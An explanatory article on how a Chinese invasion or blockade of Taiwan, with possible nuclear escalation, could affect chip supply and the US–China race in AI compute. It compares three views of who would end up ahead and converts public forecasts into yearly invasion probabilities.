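# A Chinese invasion of Taiwan: nuclear escalation, the aftermath, and the AI race of the 2030s

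## Taiwan, its chip industry and the two nuclear powers

Taiwan is an island off the south-eastern coast of China, with an elected government, its own armed forces and about 23 million people. The People's Republic of China claims it as Chinese territory. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but does not say whether it would fight to defend the island. Taiwan also makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, including most of the processors used to train artificial intelligence (AI). A war over the island could bring China and the United States, both nuclear powers, into direct combat. In the same weeks, it could cut off chips that American AI companies depend on heavily and Chinese companies depend on less. The fighting, any nuclear escalation and the remaining capacity to make chips would all affect which country was better placed to build advanced AI in the 2030s.

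### The dispute

The dispute began with the Chinese civil war. Japan had ruled Taiwan for fifty years when it lost the Second World War in 1945, and the Republic of China, which then governed the mainland, took over the island. In 1949 the Communist Party won the civil war and founded the People's Republic in Beijing. The defeated government retreated to Taiwan, which still calls itself the Republic of China, and the People's Republic has never ruled there. The Kuomintang, the party that had lost the civil war, kept the island under martial law until 1987. Taiwan held its first direct presidential election in 1996. The presidency has since passed peacefully between the two main parties three times, according to *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing by the US Congress's Congressional Research Service.

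Those two parties differ most over China. President Lai Ching-te, of the Democratic Progressive Party, says Taiwan is already a sovereign country. The Kuomintang wants to lower tension through engagement and stays open to eventual unification with a democratic mainland. *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that Lai's party won ten of the 22 top posts in local elections on 28 November 2026, up from five in 2022, though the Kuomintang kept the capital. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has promised to "strive for peaceful reunification" but refused to rule out force.

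The United States recognised the government in Taipei as the government of all China until 1979, when it switched recognition to Beijing. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China but, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* explains, takes no position of its own on who has sovereignty. Also in 1979, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, under which the United States supplies Taiwan with arms for its defence and maintains its own capacity to resist an attack on the island. The act leaves open whether the United States would use that capacity, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. Supporters usually argue that it restrains both sides, because Beijing has to plan for an American intervention and Taipei cannot count on one if it provokes a war by declaring independence.

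Presidents have kept to this policy unevenly. Joe Biden said four times that the United States would defend Taiwan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan Background and US Relations* (2025). When Xi asked Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026 whether it would, Trump replied "I don't talk about that", as he told reporters quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Refuses to Commit to Defending Taiwan After Xi Raises It Directly*. On the same trip he told Fox News that he was holding back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, and he called it a bargaining chip with China. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told Congress the next month that policy had not changed. The two presidents met again in Washington in September but did not discuss Taiwan in any detail, according to Chew (2026), *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*.

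No one outside the White House can predict from this record what an American president would do if China invaded, and perhaps people inside it can't either. A war over Taiwan would therefore not necessarily become a war between China and the United States, which would carry most of the nuclear danger.

### From blockade to invasion

The US Department of War's latest annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), sets out four options for using force against Taiwan that Beijing is probably considering. In the mildest, China would combine cyberattacks and a few limited strikes with economic and diplomatic pressure, in the hope of frightening Taipei into negotiating. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, could instead open a campaign of missile and air strikes on Taiwan's air bases, radar sites and leadership.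 The department doubts that the PLA's services can yet coordinate such strikes fast enough to find the targets they missed and hit them again.

In a blockade, China would use ships, aircraft or missiles to stop trade with Taiwan without landing troops there. The department expects that a blockade would last weeks or months, possibly with missile strikes and the seizure of some offshore islands. The PLA practised closing Taiwan's main ports in two large exercises in 2024 that included the Chinese coast guard.

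An invasion is an amphibious and airborne assault meant to take Taiwan's main island. Seizing Kinmen or Matsu, small island groups that Taiwan governs just off the Chinese coast, would be an act of war but not an invasion in this sense. An invading force would have to win control of the air and the sea, break through the shore defences, hold a beachhead and then bring in troops and supplies faster than the defenders could destroy them. The department considers an invasion the riskiest and most decisive of the options. It also judges that the Chinese navy almost certainly lacks the ships for an assault on that scale, which is presumably why the PLA keeps training with civilian vessels. In November 2026 satellites photographed barges and other civilian ships forming a floating bridge about 800 metres long in a bay opposite Taiwan. A security official told Reuters that the drill was practice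 for taking small islands quickly, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Imagini din satelit dezvăluie că China testează o nouă metodă de debarcare*.

*Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) points out that Beijing might well combine these options, and a blockade that failed to make Taipei concede could turn into a landing. The difference still matters a great deal for chips, because a blockade could leave every factory idle but intact, while an invasion could wreck them. Either might come with little notice, which would leave chip buyers little time to build up stocks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taiwan* (2025), written for Congress, attributes the short notice to China's constant military activity near the island and to new equipment such as mobile piers.

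If American forces joined the fight, both sides would have nuclear weapons, though Taiwan itself has none. China has long-range missiles in silos, on road-mobile launchers and on submarines. It also has nuclear-capable bombers and shorter-range missiles that could deliver a nuclear warhead within the region. The United States has long-range missiles in silos and on submarines, as well as nuclear-armed bombers, but no mobile launchers on land. Its arsenal is much larger than China's.

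### How companies make an AI accelerator

AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, processors built to do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Compute is the computing power these chips supply. An accelerator goes through five steps on its way to a data centre, and a war would disrupt some of them much more than others.

Chipmaking starts with design. Engineers at companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google, mostly in the United States, use specialised software to lay out tens of billions of transistors, and the result is a set of files. Nvidia owns no factory that could turn those files into chips. Huawei does the same design work in China for its own accelerators.

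The next step is fabrication, which Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates. TSMC makes chips to its clients' designs. Machines in its plants, known as fabs, coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the pattern for one layer onto it, and etch away or fill in the lines. They repeat this for dozens of layers, and a single wafer spends months in the fab. Leading-edge chips are made with the most advanced of these processes, and their finest layers require extreme ultraviolet light. Kumar (2026) notes in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines for this. Kumar puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips above 90 per cent, with most of its production in Taiwan.

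Each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because a fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. Memory makers stack eight, twelve or more memory dies (a die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron supply nearly all the HBM on the world market. HBM production also depends on Taiwan, though less than fabrication does. Micron opened a plant in the Taiwanese city of Taichung in 2023 (Hunter, 2023, *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions*). SK Hynix buys the logic die at the bottom of its HBM4 stacks from TSMC.

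The next step, advanced packaging, joins the processor to its memory. TSMC sets the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin base with extremely fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a larger, board-like substrate. Ordinary circuit-board wiring is far too coarse to move data between processor and memory at the speed an accelerator needs. TSMC does most of this packaging in Taiwan too. Even dies made at its Arizona plant have been shipped to Taiwan for packaging, so a fab in the United States does not by itself give the country a supply chain that bypasses the island.

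The last step is server assembly. Contract manufacturers fit the accelerators onto boards with ordinary processors, network links, power supplies and cooling, then wire the boards into racks. Several of the largest, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, are Taiwanese. These firms already have factories in Mexico, the United States and other countries, and this is probably the easiest of the Taiwanese steps to do elsewhere.

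The world therefore depends most on Taiwan for fabrication and packaging, and one company, TSMC, does most of both. Capturing TSMC would not necessarily let China continue production. Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, argued in 2022 that nobody could control it by force, because its fabs work only in constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Liu had an obvious interest in making TSMC look like a poor target. But Hunter also quotes Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, who agrees that the fabs could hardly run without imported gases, chemicals, spare parts and maintenance. A blockade that cut off these imports could stop production without any attack on the fabs.

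A war in Taiwan that stopped production at TSMC would first cut off the supply of new chips. Accelerators already running in data centres would keep working as long as they had power, cooling and occasional spare parts. The harm to each side would depend on how much compute it had already installed and how quickly it needed more.

### A chain of conditional questions

Who would come out ahead depends first on whether there is a war over Taiwan, whether the United States fights in it and, if so, whether anyone uses nuclear weapons. It also depends on how much damage the United States and China each suffer, especially to their data centres, power supply and chip plants, and on how fast each recovers. The last factor is whether all this happens before or after the decisive years in AI, if there are any, when one side gains a lead that the other can no longer undo.

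Each question takes for granted an answer to the ones before it. To find the chance that a whole chain of events comes about, a forecaster multiplies the chance of the first event by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. Damage and recovery are matters of degree, so they first need turning into events that either happen or don't. Let W be a war that the United States joins, N nuclear use, D greater damage to American AI capacity than to Chinese, R a faster Chinese recovery, and T a war that comes before the decisive years. With the vertical bar read as "given":

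P(W, N, D, R, T) = P(W) × P(N | W) × P(D | W, N) × P(R | W, N, D) × P(T | W, N, D, R)

The full story can be very unlikely even if no single link looks outlandish. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of W is 20 per cent, the chance of N given W is 10 per cent, and each of the other three links has a 50 per cent chance. The product is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or one in 400.

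Errors multiply in the same way. If the true chance of nuclear use in such a war is 30 per cent, the result triples to three in 400, however carefully the forecaster estimated the other links. Small errors in the same direction also compound. If all five estimates are too low by a factor of 1.5, the product is too low by a factor of about 7.6, and one in 400 becomes roughly one in 53.

The second factor in the formula is the chance of nuclear use once American and Chinese forces are already killing each other. This could be far higher than the chance in an ordinary year, and the two are easy to confuse. It also depends on how the war unfolds, since a stalled blockade and a failing invasion would put very different pressure on the leaders in Beijing. Timing comes last in the formula but affects the earlier factors, because the date of the war determines how many chips each side has installed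 and how many fabs stand outside Taiwan. The factors can be multiplied in any order, provided that each estimate takes account of everything already assumed.

A tiny product does not settle who comes out ahead, because either country could end up in front by several routes. The overall chance that China leads is a sum over the branches:

P(China leads) = P(no W) × P(leads | no W) + P(W, no N) × P(leads | W, no N) + P(W, N) × P(leads | W, N)

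With the same invented numbers, the branch without such a war has a weight of 80 per cent, the conventional war 18 per cent and the nuclear war 2 per cent. Even if a nuclear war were certain to give China the lead, that branch would add only two percentage points to China's overall probability of leading. If the question is instead who would lead *given* a war between the two powers, the first branch no longer applies, and the weights become 90 per cent conventional and 10 per cent nuclear. An error in the estimated likelihood of war then doesn't directly affect the answer, though an error about the kind of war or its timing still does.

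## Three views of who would come out ahead in AI

Most writers on a war over Taiwan expect it to slow AI development in both the United States and China for a while, but they disagree about which country would be ahead afterwards. Some think the United States would lose more, some think China would, and others expect such heavy losses on both sides that the race would slow or stop, or somebody else would take the lead. The arguments for each view are spread across several authors, few of whom make a complete case.

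### Losing more and falling behind

The United States buys far more AI chips than China, so it has more to lose if a war stops the supply. It could still be ahead at the end of the war, because it would also have more chips already running.

Some simple bookkeeping separates the two effects. Let S be the compute a country still has running once the supply from Taiwan stops, and let a be the compute it can add each year without Taiwan. After t years it has

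compute = S + a × t

If China starts behind but adds more each year, it draws level after

t = (S(US) − S(China)) / (a(China) − a(US))

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 2. Before the war, the United States was adding 8 units a year and China 2. The war cuts both to 1 unit a year. The United States loses seven eighths of its new supply and China loses half, but the United States stays 8 units ahead because both now add compute at the same rate. China would catch up in four years if it could add 3 units a year while the United States was stuck at 1, or in sixteen years if it could add only 1.5.

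This is crude, because both rates would rise as new plants opened, old chips would fail, and attacks could destroy part of either stock. But it helps identify the disagreement, which is mostly about how fast each country could add compute without Taiwan and whether the years that matter most in AI come before or after China catches up.

### The United States loses more

Former American officials and members of Taiwan's government often argue that the United States has more at stake. Their case runs roughly as follows:

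1. The United States stays ahead by adding compute faster than anyone else, and almost all of its new compute passes through Taiwan.
2. A war or a long blockade would stop that supply, and the United States would need years to replace it.
3. China would lose less, because it is already building a supply of AI chips that does not depend on Taiwan.
4. The years of American shortage could be the years that decide the race.

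A war over Taiwan would end the United States' lead in AI, and might give China a lead that the United States could not win back.

Few people dispute that the United States depends on Taiwan for AI hardware. Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin (2026), writes in *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race* that "American software dominance cannot be realized without Taiwanese hardware", and puts Taiwan's share of the world's AI servers at about 90 per cent. David Feith, who used to run technology policy at the White House National Security Council, made a similar point at a forum in Taipei in June 2026. According to Fan (2026), in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, he dismissed rumours that the United States would no longer need Taiwan within 18 months, citing its continuing need for Taiwanese chip packaging.

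A halt in chip deliveries could also cut off the money for AI. American technology companies pay for data centres partly because they expect next year's to be bigger, and investors value the companies on the same expectation. If no chips arrived, the new buildings would stand empty and would not earn the expected revenue. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* argues that a serious disruption in Taiwan would stop the American investment boom and shake stock markets, where investors have bet heavily on it. UDN's *美國AI命脈緊繫台灣 美前眾議員籲「加快軍售」* reports that Mike Gallagher, a former congressman who now runs the defence business of the software company Palantir, imagines frontier AI development at a standstill by the year after a blockade began. If they are right, the United States would have to rebuild its chip supply while private investors were pulling out.

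The claim that replacing Taiwan's chip production would take years used to rest mainly on the small number of advanced fabs elsewhere and the time needed to build new ones. The speed at which Taiwan's firms can develop new hardware together may now be harder to replace. Nvidia brings out a new generation of accelerators about once a year, and each can change the processor, memory, packaging, cooling and rack all at once. In Taiwan, the firms that do most of this work are within a few hours' drive of each other, which makes it much easier to find a fault in one part and revise the others to match. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 partners there. That figure suggests how many firms have to coordinate their work, though it doesn't show how many would be hard to replace.

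The United States could in principle end the scarcity by copying Taiwan's fabs, but a copy that opens four years later and makes today's chips would be four years behind on its first day. To keep up, it would also need packaging firms, board makers and experienced engineers around it. This is a strong argument about how much a war would slow progress in general, but a weaker one about who would win, because nobody would have Taiwan's pace after a war. An American factory making three-year-old designs could still be ahead of a Chinese one making five-year-old designs.

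The outcome therefore depends heavily on what China could do alone. American export controls have already forced Chinese developers to plan without the best foreign chips, and Chinese regulators are considering a ban on making advanced chips at foreign plants such as TSMC's, according to the same Council on Foreign Relations article. Weaker chips can also do more than chip-by-chip comparisons suggest. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* describes Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the company's chips to try to compete with an Nvidia system of 72 more powerful ones. Huawei's system uses many more chips for the same job, but that may matter little to a country that can make and power enough of them. The article also raises the possibility that China could stop depending on Taiwan's factories well before the United States does.

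The last premise is that a temporary lead in AI could become decisive, so that a chip shortage would mean defeat. David Sacks, President Trump's "AI czar", is on record in Lawfare as saying that neither country can risk letting the other develop a decisive advantage in AI. People who think such an advantage is possible often have in mind a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems, so that a one-year lead could grow instead of shrinking. If so, a few years without new chips at the wrong moment would be a catastrophe for the United States, even if its industry later recovered fully. If AI progress is more ordinary and followers can copy leaders after a modest delay, the same shortage would set the United States back a few years and perhaps cost it a great deal of money, but it could catch up. Officials' fears of a decisive lead are evidence of how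 governments might act, but much weaker evidence that such a lead is possible.

This argument depends most on the premise that China would lose less. Most people who expect China to come off worse accept that the United States depends on Taiwan and that replacing Taiwanese production would be slow, but they deny that Chinese production could grow fast enough in the meantime. A proposed ban on foreign foundries shows that Beijing wants to end its dependence on Taiwan, but it doesn't show that China has done so.

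The advocates of this argument also have reasons to stress American dependence. Lin speaks for a government that wants American protection, Palantir sells software to armed forces, and Gallagher and Feith both want more spending on Taiwan's defence. They could easily be right about that dependence, but they have little reason to dwell on what a war would do to China's AI industry.

### China loses more

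The opposite case starts from the fact that China isn't self-sufficient either:

1. China relies on foreign AI chips, bought or smuggled, and its own chip plants rely on foreign machines, materials and software.
2. A war would end legal chip sales, bring a harder crackdown on smuggling, and expose China's sea trade to blockade and sanctions.
3. The United States would keep a much larger stock of installed compute, along with the factories on its own soil and in allied countries.
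4. China could not expand its own production fast enough to overcome that advantage while it still mattered.

Conclusion: both countries would slow down, but the United States would keep its lead in compute and might even widen it.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, contains the core of this argument. Its author claims no expertise on China and is "pretty uncertain", but expects one side or the other to destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry once shooting starts. Even if China captured the island, it would probably gain little, because TSMC's advantage lies partly in its engineers' knowledge, and China would find it hard to make them cooperate after a war. The main effect would therefore be that everyone lost access to Taiwan's chips.

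China would also lose American chips. Washington would almost certainly stop selling to a country it was fighting, and it would have much stronger reasons to go after smugglers. Chinese developers would be left with the chips they already had and whatever Chinese plants could make. American developers would still have TSMC's Arizona fab and Intel, the largest American company that both designs and manufactures chips.

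The United States would also start from a stronger position. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, but argued that America's far larger and better stock of AI chips mattered more. By this argument, a war that stopped both countries from adding chips would leave America well ahead. Installed chips train new models and also run existing ones for companies, researchers and armed forces, and a country short of compute has to choose among these uses.

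Chinese chipmaking also has weak points. Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* describes how Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, produces Huawei's Ascend accelerators with Western-built lithography machines. Tom's Hardware's *The U.S. and China are engaged in a race over chip development* adds that China still relies on foreign design software and ultra-pure materials for its most advanced work. A wartime embargo wouldn't stop production immediately, because the machines are already in China and a company that expects trouble can store spare parts and chemicals. It would probably first hinder expansion, which requires new machines and is the only way China could overtake the United States.

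Chip quality is a further obstacle. A guest on ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* predicted that China would not make a chip as good as Nvidia's H100 until late 2027, about five years after Nvidia did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that, even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's production, its chips would provide only about 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

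That gap is enormous in peacetime, but it is less reassuring for the United States in a war, because TSMC makes Nvidia's processors mostly in Taiwan. To keep adding more compute than Huawei is projected to produce in 2027, the United States would need to preserve more than about 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. TSMC's Arizona fab might well make enough processors, but packaging them would be harder, because TSMC does not expect its own advanced packaging plant in Arizona to open until 2029, according to UDN's report. The comparison also leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, as well as American companies such as Google and AMD that sell or use their own accelerators.

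Export controls complicate the argument, though its supporters rarely mention this. How much China would lose in a war depends on how much it was buying beforehand. War would cut off any large supply of good chips that Washington had been selling it, but if the controls had worked well, China would already have lost much of that supply in peacetime and its companies would have had time to adapt. More effective controls are therefore likely to leave China with less compute at the outbreak, and the war would do less extra damage to its supply. The claim that controls hold China back now is compatible with the claim that war would set it back much further, but evidence for the first weakens the second.

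The allied factories are also at risk. South Korea's memory plants are within range of Chinese missiles, as are the Japanese firms that supply many of the materials and machines for chipmaking. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in 2025 that an attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, which under Japanese law would permit the use of its armed forces, as the Straits Times article explains. An ally that fights can help protect the sea lanes on which the remaining chip trade depends, but it can also become a target.

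China's sea trade is exposed for similar reasons. China imports oil, ores and chipmaking supplies by ship, and it pays for them partly with exports to countries that might join a sanctions campaign. A long interruption would leave it with less money for data centres and fewer chips to put in them. But a blockade probably wouldn't stop Chinese fabs, according to the LessWrong post. It says they would be hard to shut down without bombing and would have a good chance of surviving a war that was not mainly about AI. This is a large concession, because the surviving fabs could increase their output.

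The case therefore depends most on the premise that China could not expand production fast enough. According to the LessWrong post, who would be ahead in compute likewise depends on how quickly American production grows compared with Chinese production, and its author asks for someone to model this properly. A large initial stock gives the United States time to rebuild but doesn't guarantee that it will.

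A settlement could also undo the advantage without any Chinese breakthrough. Beijing might blockade Taiwan or seize a few outlying islands and then bargain, with TSMC's plants still standing. The post warns that Washington could loosen export controls, or even let China have technology from TSMC or ASML, as part of a deal. An American government that did not think advanced AI was decisive might consider this a minor concession, and might even welcome a larger market for American companies. China would then have better chips than it had before the crisis.

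### Both are set back too far for the lead to matter

Both of these arguments assume that most data centres keep running and that somebody goes on making chips. The third view rejects that assumption, at least for a large war:

1. A war would cut both countries off from Taiwan's chips and from trade with each other.
2. The fighting would spread to what AI depends on at home, including chip plants, data centres, power grids and communications.
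3. Nuclear use would make this far worse, and both governments would put their remaining power, money and engineers into recovery.
4. Neither country would rebuild soon enough for its pre-war lead in AI to count for much.

Conclusion: the race would slow drastically or stop, and if it resumed, other countries might be the ones in front.

A milder version holds that war would only bring the two programmes level. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story, describes a race between OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. The forum post *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* uses its numbers and adds an invasion. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and "aligned" means that it reliably does what its makers intend.) The post is an amateur exercise, and its two invasion dates, March and November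 2026, have passed without an invasion. It is still useful because its argument is explicit enough to check.

OpenBrain begins in May 2025 with about nine times DeepCent's compute. Its compute grows by a factor of 3.4 a year and DeepCent's by a factor of five, so without a war DeepCent would catch up in January 2031. The invasion leaves American companies with between a twelfth and an eighteenth of their former supply of new chips. The American government responds by giving OpenBrain its rivals' compute, which multiplies OpenBrain's own by 2.5, while DeepCent gains as much from a merger of Chinese efforts. If the invasion happens in November 2026, the two companies have done about the same total amount of computing 41 months after the start. The author finds this alarming for safety, because a company that is level with a rival may feel that it can't slow down to check that its AI is aligned,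 as a company with a comfortable lead could.

The result depends heavily on the assumption, in the post's computer code, that the invasion cuts OpenBrain's supply of new chips while DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold every year. If both companies had stopped adding chips in November 2026, the same starting figures and growth rates would have left OpenBrain with nearly five times DeepCent's compute. The levelling comes from Chinese growth during the war, but people who expect China to lose more from the war dispute that growth. The model is therefore better evidence of what would follow from a fast Chinese build-up than of what a war would do to both countries.

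The outcome also depends on how compute turns into progress, and the post considers two rules. Under the first, progress is proportional to compute, so four times the chips gives four times the progress. Under the second, progress grows with the square root of compute, so four times the chips only doubles it. Under the square-root rule, OpenBrain's head start survives the invasion unless China steals its best model. If the theft happens in January 2027, two months after the invasion, the American lead shrinks to about eight months. Stealing the model might therefore help China's position as much as a whole chip industry would, but only if China then had enough compute to make good use of it.

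The case for a real halt rests on trade as a whole, not only chips. China is the world's largest manufacturer, and the United States is one of its biggest customers. American data centres need transformers, batteries, cables and many other parts, some of which come from China. Chinese factories need foreign buyers and imported fuel. If trade between the two countries stopped, each government could still print money for AI, but it might struggle to buy what a data centre needs.

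Attacks on the United States itself could do even more damage. A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can disable electronics and power grids over a wide area, and large cyberattacks might also bring down parts of a grid. The argument that China loses more rests mainly on America's installed compute, and a power failure lasting months would make much of that compute useless even if every chip survived. The United States has more to lose from such a failure than China because it has more compute.

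If leaders came to see AI as decisive during the war, they would have a reason to target it. The LessWrong post on war timelines predicts attacks on fabs and data centres in that case, and suggests that enough mutual sabotage could greatly delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It also describes a scenario in which China disables American fabs, perhaps by cyberattack, and the United States does the same to Chinese ones. Perhaps nobody would then be making advanced chips, but the United States might still stay ahead because of its larger existing stock, if the data centres survived.

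War can also speed up research. Governments at war spend money quickly, override planning rules and put scientists on military problems. *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a question on a play-money forecasting site, asks whether this boost would outweigh the damage to the chip supply. One commenter there thinks not, because the war would probably be too short for the research to make up for the lost chips. That seems plausible for new technology, which takes years to develop. It is less convincing if a government pools the chips already in its country, as the United States does in the OpenBrain model, because the leading project could then have more compute than ever even if the nation's total shrank.

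This view is strongest if nuclear weapons are used. If either country lost cities or most of its power grid, the survivors would have more urgent concerns than its position in AI. The available forecasts give only a rough idea of how likely both AI programmes are to collapse in this way. In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger forecast that an invasion would add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a man-made catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Nuclear war accounts for 0.9 points of that, and AI and biological risks for the other 0.6. These figures are personal judgements, and they count only disasters on a global scale. A far smaller nuclear attack, with a death toll well below that threshold, could still wreck an AI industry.

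The idea that the race would pass to others is the least developed part of the argument. A successor would need data centres, reliable power, skilled researchers and a way to get more chips. Outside China, Taiwan and the United States, the countries with the most important chip industries include South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, all American allies. Some might be fighting, and all would be without Taiwan's chips. A neutral country with many imported accelerators might be better placed for a year or two, but it would find them just as hard to replace.

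This view depends mostly on the premise that the war would reach both homelands. A blockade that the United States did not contest would probably leave American and Chinese data centres undamaged, and even a naval war might do so if both sides avoided targets on land. The damage would also have to be heavy on both sides, because if only one country lost its power grid, the other would come out far ahead.

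### The questions on which the views part

The three views disagree much less about how the chip industry works than about the answers to these questions:

- **When would the war begin, and would the shortage fall in any decisive years for AI?** An early war would catch the United States with few plants outside Taiwan, but China with a small domestic supply too.
- **What kind of war would it be, and would the United States fight?** An uncontested blockade, a naval war and a campaign against targets on the mainland would do very different things to each country's chips and trade.
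- **Would anyone use nuclear weapons, and against what?** A strike on ships at sea might leave both AI industries standing. Strikes on cities, or an electromagnetic pulse over a power grid, might not.
- **How much installed compute would each side have, and how much would keep running?** The American lead in existing chips is worth little without power, and it matters most if new chips stay scarce for years.
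- **How fast could each side make complete accelerators without Taiwan?** The count has to include memory and packaging as well as processors, and it has to cover allied factories that could themselves come under attack.
- **How well could the United States and its allies cut China off?** The answer depends on Chinese stockpiles, on smuggling, and on how long Chinese plants can run and expand without foreign machines, parts and materials.
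- **How much economic damage would each country suffer?** Chips are of little use to a government or a company that can no longer pay for data centres and the power to run them.
- **How far can theft, better algorithms or pooled chips make up for lost supply?** The more they can, the less a count of each country's chips reveals about who is ahead in AI.
- **Who would control Taiwan's plants and engineers afterwards, and on what terms?** China gains little from ruined fabs and unwilling staff, but it could gain a lot from a settlement that leaves production intact and opens it to Chinese buyers.

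## How likely a war over Taiwan is, and by when

Forecasts made between late 2025 and mid-2026 imply a roughly 5 to 11 per cent chance that China will invade Taiwan in any given year of the late 2020s. A smaller group of forecasters thinks a blockade is more likely than an invasion. American intelligence agencies don't publish a percentage, but in March 2026 they judged that Beijing had no plan to invade in 2027. There has never been a comparable war, so nobody can check these estimates against past cases, and a difference of a few percentage points between two of them means very little.

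### What the 2027 warnings claimed

The idea that 2027 is the dangerous year comes largely from Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific. In March 2021 he said that the threat to Taiwan would be manifest this decade, "in fact, in the next six years", which means by March 2027 (quoted in Improve the News' *Will China invade Taiwan*). The prediction was loose, since a threat can be manifest without an attack. Improve the News also cites Jessica Chen Weiss, an American scholar of Chinese politics, who in 2023 called fears of an early invasion overblown.

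The CIA, then under William Burns, made the narrower claim that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the centenary of its founding. The Australian think tank ASPI points out that being ready by 2027 doesn't mean Beijing will order an invasion that year. The Pentagon's report of late 2025 was also about ability. According to Reuters' summary, the US military believed that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, and was refining options to take the island by "brute force" if necessary.

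According to Reuters, the intelligence agencies judged in their annual threat report of March 2026 that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. They think Beijing would rather get the island without force. They also repeated an earlier judgement that the PLA was making "steady but uneven" progress on the capabilities it would need.

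All of these claims except perhaps Davidson's can be true together, although headlines presented the March report as a retreat from the earlier warnings. Xi can want an army that could take Taiwan in 2027 without wanting to use it then, for instance because a credible threat helps him bargain. Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air Force's Air War College, writes that Beijing has not tried to invade "both because it could not and because it did not want to". If the PLA meets its goal, only the first of those reasons weakens. So 2027 is better understood as the year when an invasion might start to become practical, and the risk could easily be higher in 2029 or 2031.

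The shortage of ships that the Pentagon reported also makes it doubtful that the PLA will meet the goal. Because the leader set the deadline, officers have a reason to report that they are ready when they are not.

The March judgement deserves a fair amount of weight for 2026 but much less for 2030. Analysts can count landing ships in satellite images, but only Xi and a few others may know of a plan to attack, and the word "currently" in the judgement allows for a change of mind. The agencies also report to a president who has played down the danger that China will attack while he is in office, so they had little political reason to exaggerate the risk and perhaps some reason to understate it.

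### Putting the forecasts on one scale

Public forecasts give percentages, but each has its own deadline and definition of an invasion. Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) collects predictions from volunteers who compete for points and reputation. An invasion counts only if China deploys at least 1,000 PLA personnel to Taiwan to bring the main island under its rule, according to a user who quotes the condition on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. The forecast for 2025 closed on 1 January 2025, so "by 2028" seems to mean before 1 January 2028. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* follows Metaculus' resolution.

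People bet real money on Polymarket. A "yes" share pays one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 13 cents corresponds to a probability of about 13 per cent. News reports often misdescribe this as 13 per cent of bettors expecting a war. According to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, a page that tracks one of these contracts, China must begin a military offensive intended to establish control over any territory Taiwan governs, even a single inhabited island. Lusa's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026) reports the price of a similar contract that ends a year earlier.

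A 35 per cent chance before 2030 and a 13 per cent chance by the end of 2027 are hard to compare directly. If P is the chance of an invasion over n years, and p is the chance in each year, assumed constant, then the chance of getting through all n years without an invasion is (1 − p)^n. This has to equal 1 − P, which gives

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

In late October 2025, Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion before 2028 at 15 per cent. About 2.2 years remained, so the yearly chance was 1 − 0.85^(1/2.2), or about 7 per cent. Someone who took "by 2028" to mean the end of 2028 would spread the same risk over 3.2 years and get 5 per cent a year. The table applies the formula to each forecast.

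| Event | Where and when | Forecasters or money | Deadline | Chance | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Metaculus, July 2025 | not given | before 2030 | 30% | 8% |
| Invasion | Metaculus, July 2025 | not given | before 2035 | 41% | 5% |
| Invasion | Metaculus, 26 October 2025 | 858 people | before 2028 | 15% | 7% |
| Invasion | Metaculus, 18 November 2025 | 886 people | before 2028 | 10% | 5% |
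| Invasion | Manifold, 19 April 2026 | about 1,000 traders | before 2030 | 35% | 11% |
| Invasion | Polymarket, 8 May 2026 (Lusa) | nearly $26 million | end of 2026 | 7% | 11% |
| Attack on any inhabited island | Polymarket, 29 July 2026 (Orrery) | $2.3 million | end of 2027 | 13% | 9% |
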